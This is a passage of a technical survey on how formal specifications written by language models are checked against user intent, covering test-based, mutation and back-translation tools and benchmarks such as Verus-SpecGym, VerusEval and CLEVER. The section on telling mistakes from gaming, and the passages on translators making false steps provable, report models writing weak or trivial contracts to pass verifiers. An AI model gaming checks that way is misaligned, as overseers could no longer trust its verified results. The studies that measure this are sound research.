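The part a person has to read can be much shorter than the proof. GPT-5.5 produced 6,052 lines of proof files for one of Vero's projects, a contract that records deposits. Once the audits have passed, nobody needs to check the reasoning in those files line by line, but someone still has to read the project's 79 specifications and the definitions they use, and decide whether they describe the contract its users want.

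## Ways to check a specification against intent

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent "exists only in the user's head". But users leave partial records of their intent, such as example answers, a description in English or code that already works. Software can check a specification against these records, which leaves the user less to judge.

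### Testing the specification

The input-output examples that programmers use to test code can also test a specification, even before any code exists. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Both words have a different meaning when they describe Hoare's rules.)

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, expressed both measures as Hoare triples. Write φ(x, y) for the postcondition, where x is the input and y the output. Each test pairs an input i with a correct output o. The postcondition is sound on the tests if this triple holds for all of them:

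{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

The "program" here only assigns the known answer, so the verifier checks the postcondition against one example at a time. To measure completeness, the tool replaces o with wrong outputs and reports the share that the postcondition rejects. Huang and colleagues' training reward works in much the same way.

For a method that finds the elements two arrays share, GPT-4 wrote a contract with two postconditions. With ∈ for "is in", the first requires for every number x that

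x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b).

In words, everything in the result must occur in both arrays. The second postcondition forbids repeats in the result. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool makes wrong outputs by dropping an element or inserting a random one, so five of them might look like this:

| Output | All in both arrays? | No repeats? | Contract accepts it? |
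|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (correct) | yes | yes | yes |
| [4] | yes | yes | yes |
| [5] | yes | yes | yes |
| [4, 5, 9] | no | yes | no |
| [8, 4, 5] | no | yes | no |
| [4, 5, 4] | yes | no | no |

The contract is sound on this test, but it rejects only three of the five wrong outputs. That gives a completeness score of 0.6, the same score Lahiri's tool reported. The contract doesn't require the result to include *every* shared element. Changing ⇒ to ⇔ ("exactly when") fixes this, so that only [4, 5] and [5, 4] pass. Human reviewers had labelled the original contract strong.

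Lahiri considered a stricter test, which a contract would pass only if it ruled out every output except the expected one. But the corrected contract would fail this test, since [5, 4] is also an acceptable output. The nearly right contract would also get the same score as `ensures true`.

The measures depend on the test examples, which can be incomplete or wrong. None of the three tests for this problem has an array with a repeated number, so they can't show whether a number that occurs twice in both arrays should appear twice in the result. A contract for either reading would get a full score. In the same collection, a copying mistake in one test gave the cube of 5 as 25, which made a contract fail the soundness check.

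Even a single example can be hard for a verifier to check. To confirm that 97 is prime, it has to show that no number from 2 to 96 divides it, which Dafny's solver may not do without help. Because of such problems and the limits of its simple parser, Lahiri's prototype could check only 64 of 153 contracts.

### Vacuity checks and mutation

A simple way to check for a vacuous contract is to have the verifier try to prove `false` from the precondition alone. If the proof succeeds, no input meets the precondition. Finding one input that meets the precondition rules this out. The check catches `requires false` and contradictory requirements, but not a precondition that is too narrow. For example, a contract for swapping two numbers might assume that the first number is 0. Many inputs meet that precondition, so the contract passes the check, but it doesn't cover most swaps.

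Mutation testing looks for weak postconditions by deliberately breaking the code while leaving the contract unchanged. If the broken code still verifies, the contract has a gap. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, give the example of a function that adds one to every number in a list. Its contract requires each number in the result to be one more than the number at the same position in the input. If a mutation adds a line that deletes the last number, the function returns [2, 3] for [1, 2, 3] and still verifies, because the contract covers only the numbers that remain. The contract also needs to require the result to have the same length as the input.

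Some changes ought to survive, however. A sorting contract should accept both quicksort and merge sort, so replacing one with the other doesn't reveal a fault. Ji and Xu's tool, FAST, uses the project's own tests to tell the cases apart:

| Changed code verifies? | Changed code passes the tests? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The specification has a gap |
| yes | yes | The change is harmless, or the specification and tests share a gap |
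| no | yes | The tests have a gap, or the verifier could not find a proof |
| no | no | Both caught the change |

In a large program, most random edits break something the specification covers, so few pass verification. FAST therefore counts the verification errors each variant causes, keeps the variants with the fewest, and edits those again. In effect, it searches for incorrect programs that pass, which an AI agent under pressure to pass verification might also end up doing.

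Ji and Xu used FAST to find 13 gaps in the specifications of the Diem Payment Network, a blockchain payment system, and 21 in those of S2N, Amazon's software for encrypted connections. Dedicated teams of formal methods experts had written both sets of specifications. FAST can't show that no gaps remain, and it can't find a requirement missing from both the code and the tests.

### Comparing code, contract and description

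Functions often come with a short English description as well as code and a formal contract. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares all three in pairs and in both directions, which makes six checks. One check is ordinary verification of the code against the contract. In each of the other five, GPT-4 writes a new version of one account from another, and Clover compares it with the original. Dafny tries to prove that two contracts are equivalent, GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions match, and two programs are compared by running them on five test inputs. Clover accepts a function only if it passes all six checks.

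Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny and four faulty variants of each. All 240 variants still verified. With ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the faulty ones. The table gives the share of faulty variants that each check rejected:

| Check | Description changed | Contract weakened | Contract and description weakened | Contract and code changed |
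|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the code against the contract | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write code from the contract | 5% | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| Write a contract from the description | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Describe the contract | 57% | 22% | 7% | 45% |
| Write code from the description | 62% | 7% | 30% | 92% |
| Describe the code | 90% | 0% | 72% | 67% |

Writing a new contract from the description worked best, probably because Dafny compared the two contracts by proof. Describing the contract worked badly because GPT-4 tended to accept two descriptions as equivalent unless they contradicted each other, so it often missed an omitted requirement.

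Clover needs a description precise enough to determine one output for every input. A user's request to "remove duplicates" is not that precise. Clover also could not handle programs with helper functions. These two limits ruled out 17 of the 50 programs in an outside collection. Clover rejected 9 of the other 33, and 6 of those 9 were faulty.

The equivalence score in *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses only the code and the contract. It requires that the code meet the contract and that the contract permit only what the code does. In one example, a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its contract requires only that the result be at least a. Dafny takes an arbitrary value that meets the contract and tries to prove that it equals the function's result. The proof fails because, with a = 3 and b = 7, the contract permits both 3 and 7. Since Dafny reasons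 about a call only from its contract, this is essentially Silva and colleagues' test of whether two calls must return the same result.

Only 61% of Clover's own programs and 43% of those in DafnyBench passed. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence of poor contracts, but a proof can also fail for other reasons. They call one contract, for swapping an array's first and last elements, weak because it doesn't require the array to keep its length. Dafny arrays can never change length, so the requirement they added doesn't strengthen the contract. The original proof probably failed because of how they set it up.

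Code and contract can also match each other and both be wrong. When models had to write both for new problems, GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate, at 2.65%, but many of its matching pairs solved a simplified version of the task. In another case, the task was to count the ways of arranging n players in a tournament bracket. The model's code and contract both gave 2^(n − 1), which is the number of possible outcomes once the bracket is fixed. The program still passed 85% of the model-written tests for the problem.

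Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step. One model translates the contract back into English, and a second model, the judge, compares the translation with the request. In the tournament example, the judge correctly gave a low score, 5 out of 100, but its printed explanation is about revenues at a ski resort, which neither text mentions. Two problems were mixed up either in the judge's output or in the paper's appendix, so this example isn't good evidence that the judge identified the fault.

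### Translating the contract back into English

Amster and colleagues built their tool claimcheck around the same kind of translation and measured how much it helps. One model reads the contract, without seeing the request, and writes in English what the contract guarantees. A second model, the judge, compares this text with the request, decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names any differences.

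The request is hidden from the translating model because it could bias the translation. A model given the request "sort a list" may translate the contract as a description of sorting even if it isn't one. For the method that should remove the front element of an array, the translation stated that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the judge then detected that the wrong element was missing.

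The benchmark has 3,234 rows, each pairing a request with a formal statement. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts from Clover's collection, which are the most relevant to software. The rest are competition mathematics problems stated in the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Most of the faulty rows were made by altering a correct formal statement, so a judge could score well just by noticing signs of editing. Amster and colleagues therefore included 1,029 harmless rewrites, such as two `ensures` clauses joined by "and". All 182 faulty Dafny rows still verify, so a verifier alone would not catch any of them.

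The main measure is macro recall, which averages the percentage of faithful rows the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty rows it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50. In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees the request and the formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
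| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge also gets the list. Claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than that row, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. On Lean, it caught fewer faults, 88.4% against 95.9%, which would be a bad trade for anyone more worried about missed errors than about extra reviewing.

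Claimcheck caught 94.5% of faulty Dafny contracts and accepted 91.7% of faithful ones. Suppose a team checks 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are faulty, and the tool performs equally well. It would flag about 95 faulty contracts and 75 faithful ones, so a person would have to read about 170. The 830 it accepted would include around 5 faulty contracts. That would save a lot of reading, but it would not be enough for software in which one wrong contract could be disastrous.

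Letting the translating model see the request reduced the share of faulty rows caught by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the request influenced the translation. The share of faithful rows accepted held steady or rose, so overall scores fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points.

The benefit depends heavily on the judge. With weaker judges, the two-step method gained up to 27 points over a single call. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call. When that call included the list, the two methods scored within a point of each other. On Dafny, for example, the single call scored 95.6 and the two-step method 95.3. These comparisons used a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal statement, and that version did worse than the standard one in the main test. The standard version might still help a strong judge, but Amster and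 colleagues don't report that test. They also cite an earlier study, Mathesis, in which direct comparison clearly beat translation. Showing a current frontier model both texts may work about as well as the two-step method.

The benchmark consists of single contracts and theorem statements short enough to read at once, so its results may not carry over to a large project, where a contract's meaning depends on definitions in many files.

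### Asking the user about examples

If the request is ambiguous, comparing a contract with it can't settle what the user meant. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool for clarifying the request with the user. A model writes several candidate programs and tests for the same request. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs, then shows the user an input with a possible output. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

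For the request to find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask these questions:

- Should [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3]? The user answers yes.
- Should [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]? The user answers no.

The second answer shows that the user doesn't want repeats, which the three tests for GPT-4's contract did not settle. The user doesn't have to read any code or logic, and the approved examples can later serve as tests for a full contract.

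In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with it. The study was small, it used short benchmark problems, and Lahiri is one of TiCoder's developers, but the effect was large.

TiCoder only asks the user about points on which its candidate programs disagree. If every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicated item, TiCoder won't ask whether the user wanted all copies removed. Generating enough varied candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs. Lahiri suggests that users of larger systems could instead review class invariants, properties that hold throughout a module. One well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions.

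### Finding bugs without a written specification

Most software has no formal specification, so anyone looking for errors must first work out what the code is supposed to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well models can do this. A logic bug violates a rule the program should follow, often one nobody wrote down. Ordinary tools often miss these bugs because the program may not crash.

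The researchers collected 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and asked it for inputs that would trigger a bug. An input counted if the faulty and repaired versions of the program responded differently. In some trials the researchers also told the model which rule the code should follow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

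| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (exploring a program's paths with a solver), directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

The model found nearly every bug when given the rule, while the best method without it found about half. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out what the code should do. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the researchers already knew the bugs when they supplied the rules. A developer would have to choose among many possible rules, most of which the code obeys.

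Newer models are better at inferring the rule. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate tests, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

This kind of search produces a failing input and a rule the input appears to break, so a person can judge whether the rule is right. It cannot recover an intention that left no trace in the code, such as when a programmer misunderstood a request and implemented the misunderstanding consistently.

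### Can a model check its own specification?

The main objection to these methods is that a model may repeat its own misunderstanding when it checks a specification it wrote, and so approve the error. This nearly happened with the tournament program, which passed most of its model-written tests.

Amster and colleagues' experiments address only part of the objection. When Gemini 3.7 Flash both wrote and judged the translations, macro recall changed by at most 1.1 points. But Gemini had not written the contracts, and the faults were deliberate edits, not a model's own misunderstandings. Hiding the request from the translating model also doesn't help if the judge misreads it. For example, if a model mistakenly takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, the translation will correctly state that the contract requires one copy of each, and a judge that reads the request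 the same way will find no difference.

GPT-4 made this mistake in the 2024 study. Its contract for removing every number that appears more than once kept one copy of each, and the soundness check exposed the error because people had supplied the expected answers. Ji and Xu's method relies on the same kind of independence. They argue that specifications, code and tests are unlikely to share a mistake if different teams write them in different ways. Much of that protection disappears when one model writes all three from a single prompt. Using several models may restore some of it, but they could still misread the prompt in the same way.

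Running the program gives evidence that does not depend on a model's judgment. Amster and colleagues report that *Verus-SpecGym* found a model judge missed a quarter of the specification failures that its executable tests caught. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function that checks whether an image's pixel format fits a colour conversion. One special "any" value makes the function skip the comparison, so a malicious file can get past it. The check looks sound, and an AI agent reading the code would probably approve it, but running the function with that value would expose the fault.

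Running a program only shows what it does, so someone has to recognize when the result is wrong. Suppose a user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, including its first occurrence. If the program turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, the user can see the mistake, because the result should be 1, 3, 4. But if a tool picks a test list without repeats, the output will look correct.

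## How often model-written specifications match the request

In 2026, one group of researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct specifications for 51% of their problems, while another group reported valid ones for nearly 99%. The second group's problems were easier, and the two groups defined a match differently.

### Contest problems with hidden tests

The lower figure comes from *Verus-SpecGym*, which uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model reads each problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, but no program. It can check its draft against three sample tests, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right verdict on all of the problem's hidden tests, which number about 230 on average.

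Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. If Codeforces rejected a hack as an invalid input, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack made the program produce a wrong output, the postcondition should reject that output.

A simple example is the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0, or returning −1 if the number is absent. Four specifications could each go wrong in a different way:

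| Fault | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Requires every element to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof does not cover arrays with repeats |
| Does not require a sorted array | Accepts the invalid array 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search cannot be proved |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Rejects −1 in a search for 24, which is absent | No correct program can be proved |
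| Does not require the *first* position | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 | A wrong program can be proved |

The next table shows the share of problems where each model's specification passed all the tests, and the share where it at least accepted every valid input and correct output.

| Model | Passed every test | Accepted everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
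| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the columns consists of specifications that were too loose, meaning that they accepted everything they should but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Such specifications account for nearly half of GPT-5.3 Codex's failures. The three sample tests contained only inputs and outputs that a specification should accept, so they could not show the model that its specification was too loose.

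The three open-weight models at the bottom of the ranking often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly measure their ability to write valid Verus. For at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote a specification that passed every test, which suggests that few were impossible to specify in the form the benchmark requires.

GPT-5.3 Codex could usually solve the problems it failed to specify. The researchers took 187 problems that have a single correct output for each input and for which the model had written a wrong specification. When they asked it for a Python program instead, it solved 153 of them. A contest program can use a clever method to compute the best answer, but its specification has to state what makes that answer the best, and models may get less practice at this.

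GPT-5.3 Codex also judged 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed a test, and marked 49 of them as correct. If its judgments had replaced the tests, and it had approved every correct specification, its score would have risen from 58% to about 66%.

### When the model already has the code

A model has less to work out when the program is already written. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions to verify with VeriFast, a verifier suited to programs that manipulate memory directly. Each function came in three versions, with its intended behaviour described either in English or in VeriFast's own language. The models had to add whatever the verifier still needed.

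The researchers read the models' preconditions and postconditions and judged that 92% preserved the intended behaviour. VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the functions. When the researchers repaired 50 of the failures by hand, they traced 94% of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory. In this study, models had much more trouble with the proofs than with the preconditions and postconditions.

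The 92% is easier to reach than it looks, partly because some inputs already contained a formal contract that the model only had to leave intact. Contracts for such code can also be weak. In the paper's introductory example, a function adds a value to the end of a linked list, but its contract requires only that the list have no cycles before and after. A function that returned the list unchanged would also meet that contract.

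*VerusEval* applies a stricter test to a larger collection. Four workflows that used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions. For each contract that Verus accepted, the researchers checked whether it was trivial, tested it on examples and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Of 7,081 accepted contracts, 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% failed at least one. The rest had incomplete results.

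More than half of the failed contracts failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to the reference, possibly because the solver was too weak. The researchers had a counterexample or a proof of triviality for about 24% of all accepted contracts. In one clear case, a function is supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract requires the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would permit [9].

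Models with higher pass rates did not reliably write better contracts. In one workflow, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted the output was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama, but the two models' contracts matched the reference contracts about equally often.

### Nearly every specification valid

The 99% figure comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which tested three coding agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems, each with a Lean specification written by a person. An agent first writes its own specification from the English description. A fresh copy of the agent then receives the human-written specification and tries to prove that the two are equivalent. If it cannot, it reports whether one specification has a bug or both are defensible readings of the description.

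The makers of CLEVER had reported that earlier systems managed this proof for at most 3 of the 161 problems. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, did much better:

| Run | Valid in the agent's judgement | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 147 (91.3%) | 59 (36.6%) |
| Prompt with guidelines and examples | 157 (97.5%) | 56 (34.8%) |
| Best of all runs | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |

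The last row includes a third run, in which Claude could offer up to four specifications for each problem it had not yet matched. The first two rows are more relevant to a user who asks only once.

The agents attributed many of the failed matches to flaws in the references. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were flawed, and CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the flawed references, the writer made a mistake writing the Lean, often by misplacing a condition. In most of the others, the writer misread the English description.

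Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, describe one such slip in CLEVER. For a triangle with base a and height h, the reference requires

a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2·result / a = h)).

The author presumably meant two conditions, one for a = 0 and one for a ≠ 0. As written, the whole specification applies only when a is zero, so it places no limit on the area of a real triangle. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it permits an area of 999.

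Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude did this for 34 problems, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi K2.5 for 24.

The 80 sound references are a fairer test. Claude proved a specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of them. For another 13, it read the description in a different but defensible way, most often because the description didn't make clear what should happen at the edges of the permitted inputs. For the remaining 2, it failed to write a valid specification.

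The CLEVER team agreed that those 13 descriptions have more than one valid reading. The judgement of whether Claude's specifications were valid is still mostly Claude's own, though Sosso and colleagues inspected its work and found its reasoning reliable. A defensible reading may also differ from the one a particular user has in mind, and about one in six of these short, apparently simple descriptions left room for such a difference.

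The ambiguity remained even with better instructions. With guidelines and examples, Claude attributed 2 failed matches to its own specification, down from 10, but the number of defensible mismatches rose from 22 to 31. In the third run, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had not matched with the guided prompt. Claude wrote 290 specifications, and at least one matched the reference for only 11 of those problems.

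Opus 4.6's two scores are therefore less contradictory than they seem. CLEVER's problems are short exercises, whereas Codeforces problems can be hard even for experienced programmers. The Codeforces tests also include inputs chosen to expose mistakes, and one failure is enough to reject a specification. Some of the difference may come from the agent judging its own work leniently, but in the test with GPT-5.3 Codex, a lenient judge would have added only about 8 points. The difficulty of the problems, the spending limit and Verus's requirements probably matter more.

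### Why one reference is a poor test

Comparing a model-written contract with a reference can penalise the model for improving on the reference. In *VerusEval*, the reference for finding the smallest number in an array omitted the requirement that the answer be in the array. Eleven model-written contracts included this requirement, so none of them matched. After the researchers added it to the reference, ten of the eleven matched. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspect references and found probable defects in 36.

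Two equivalent specifications can also be counted as a mismatch because nobody finds a proof that they are equivalent. For a function that adds x and y, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the result equals x + y. CLEVER's reference specification requires result − x − y = 0, which means the same thing for integers, but Nair and colleagues' automatic tool could not prove it.

A successful proof can be meaningless too. Write P(f, x) if program f behaves correctly on input x according to one specification, and Q(f, x) if it does so according to the other. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

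(∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f, so the statement holds whatever P and Q require. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing the specifications on each input separately would avoid the problem, as would requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it.

Testing against examples avoids the need for a reference proof, but the testing software can also fail. Nair and colleagues tried four ways of having GPT-5.6 Sol write Lean specifications for 189 tasks from another benchmark, VERINA. Of the 756 results, 185 passed their tests, 469 (62%) did not and 102 had no result. Errors in the testing software were involved in 357 of the 469 failures, and the researchers lacked clear evidence of a fault in the other 112. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, appears correct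 when a person reads it, but it passed none of its 20 tests because Lean could not compute a verdict. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often the model was wrong.

The same researchers wrote a specification whose postcondition passed every test but whose precondition excluded every required input. Tests of outputs alone cannot detect this, so *Verus-SpecGym* tests preconditions separately.

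### Descriptions of whole systems

Engineers also write specifications that describe how an existing system works so they can look for design errors. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether models can write such specifications in TLA+, but it does not cover contracts for individual functions. *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, the same team's article for the operating-systems research society SIGOPS, reports results for newer models.

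The benchmark gives the model the source code for each of eleven systems. To measure conformance, the researchers run the real system, record its state before and after each step, and check whether the model's specification allows that step. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the properties the system should always satisfy.

The team began the project after Claude wrote a polished specification of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. The specification resembled the one in the original Raft paper and contained little that was specific to Etcd. Models made similar mistakes with ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both, so a later vote count could be wrong.

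Sonnet's specification also ruled out a step that ZooKeeper takes in every election. If a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. The specification blocked any message from a later round, so a proof based on it would not apply to ZooKeeper's actual election protocol.

These averages come from models prompted directly. SIGOPS reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore a project, are already strong at this work. The team's agent, Specula, got full marks for conformance and required properties on the current tasks. The low scores therefore reflect how the models were used at least as much as what they can do. But the conformance check covers only steps that occurred in the recorded runs. In one run, a type of lock request never occurred, so the researchers could not check how the specification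 handled it.

### The same problem in mathematics

Mathematicians who use Lean also face the question of whether a formal statement matches the text. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K has a maximum. The correct formal version requires one point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If a translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement requires only that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed.

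In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in 227 university-level statements. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two judge models from different companies accepted it. Their own agent produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. In a random sample, the combined test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly rejections of faithful translations.

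Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A review of its 54 rejections found only 4 real translation errors, about 1% of the two models' translations. Most of the rejections were therefore the judge's mistakes, though it may also have accepted some incorrect translations.

Translations of long texts into formal language are harder to judge because a statement's meaning depends on earlier definitions and conventions. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find the faults in such translations. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an F1 score of 47.8%. F1 combines the share of faults a model found with the share of its reports that were right. When a translation had two or more faults, GPT-6 Astra found all of them only 4.5% of the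 time. A low error count from a model judge is therefore much weaker evidence of a faithful translation for a long theory than for a single statement.

Human readers also find mismatches in statements that already have proofs. A manual audit in *FormalEvolve* (2026) covered 161 proved statements from three translation methods and classed 33 as severe mismatches with the original problem.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, counted about 38 of OpenAI's October 2026 results whose Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, and the count does not show that the theorems are unproved.

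### False steps that become provable

A model can also silently correct a mistake in the text it translates. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 valid steps from mathematical arguments and altered each one to make it false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation should preserve whether the step is true or false.

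One example assumes that 3^x = 5. The researchers made the step false by changing a number in its conclusion from 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original, but as a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable, just as any program satisfies a contract with an impossible precondition.

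Four models trained for translation often turned false steps into true statements. Goedel was the best at preserving true steps, but it was also the most likely to turn false steps into true statements on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training models to produce correct Lean proofs may have taught them to repair what they translate.

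The test gives only a minimum for the number of unfaithful translations, because a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Pressure to compile can have the same effect without any special training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that left the matrix sizes incompatible. The step as written would not compile in Lean, so the system kept revising its translation until it did, which removed the kind of error the system was meant to find.

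### Does theory rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argued in October 2026 that faithful translation is harder than any computable problem. If so, no algorithm can do it correctly in every case.

A simpler argument shows that checking a translation has a similar limit. Suppose one specification requires a program to return 1, and another requires it to return 1 if some program p halts and 0 if p runs forever. They are equivalent exactly when p halts. A tool that could decide whether any two specifications are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

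These results cover all possible inputs and do not limit the success rate on ordinary requests. Dafny, for example, proves termination for many everyday programs even though termination is undecidable in general. A translator can also translate a statement without knowing whether it is true. One of CLEVER's problems depends on the Collatz conjecture, so the agents could not complete the required proof, but the benchmark still has a sound specification for it.

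The errors in these studies also have more ordinary causes. Models left out a constraint, misplaced a condition, copied a textbook protocol or chose one of two possible readings. Better models and tools can reduce all of these errors. But because of the theoretical limit, no benchmark score can show that a translator is always right, so individual specifications will still need checking.

### Telling mistakes from gaming

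A model may write a wrong specification by mistake, or because an easier specification earned it a better result. A failure rate alone doesn't show which happened, so it helps to know whether the model could have gained anything from the error.

The models in *Verus-SpecGym* had little reason to write loose specifications, because they had no program to prove and a loose specification would fail the hidden tests. Some of their specifications were too strict and rejected correct answers, which looks like ordinary error. The agents in CLEVER also had little reason to make their specifications easy, because they wrote them before they were asked to prove a program.

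*VerusEval* gives mixed evidence. The models wrote the contract and the proof together, so a weak contract could help them pass. But of the contracts that failed the comparison with the reference, 42.5% were provably at least as strong as it, and only 15.9% were provably at least as weak. Only 104 of the 7,081 accepted contracts were trivial.

One workflow, AutoVerus, did produce many trivial contracts. It was designed to prove contracts supplied by someone else, and the researchers adapted it to write its own. With GPT-4o, about 13% of its contracts had a postcondition that is always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus, another workflow using the same model. Verus also accepted slightly more of AutoVerus's output than StarVerus's, 77.0% against 73.4%. These results would be expected if weakening a contract were easier for a workflow than proving it, but the two workflows also differ in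 other ways.

Cornish and colleagues' paired steps show whether a translator's errors tend to make false steps true or true steps false. Careless translation should produce some errors of both kinds, but Goedel often made false steps true and rarely did the reverse. This doesn't prove that training caused Goedel to favor provable statements, because a helpful human translator might also assume that the author meant something true and correct an apparent slip.

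To establish the cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare the specifications they write. Yan and colleagues did this for contracts written from finished code, and the model rewarded only for passing the verifier wrote weaker contracts. None of these 2026 measurements repeats that experiment with plain-English requests.

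## What people still had to specify in large verified systems

The measurements so far mostly concern contracts that a person can read in a few minutes, whereas a working system may have thousands of functions. Recent large projects only partly fit the expectation that specification will take the most work if models now write most of the proofs. Some relied on thousands of lines of specification, while another used one sentence that applied equally well to more than a hundred libraries.

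### seL4, when proof was the expensive part

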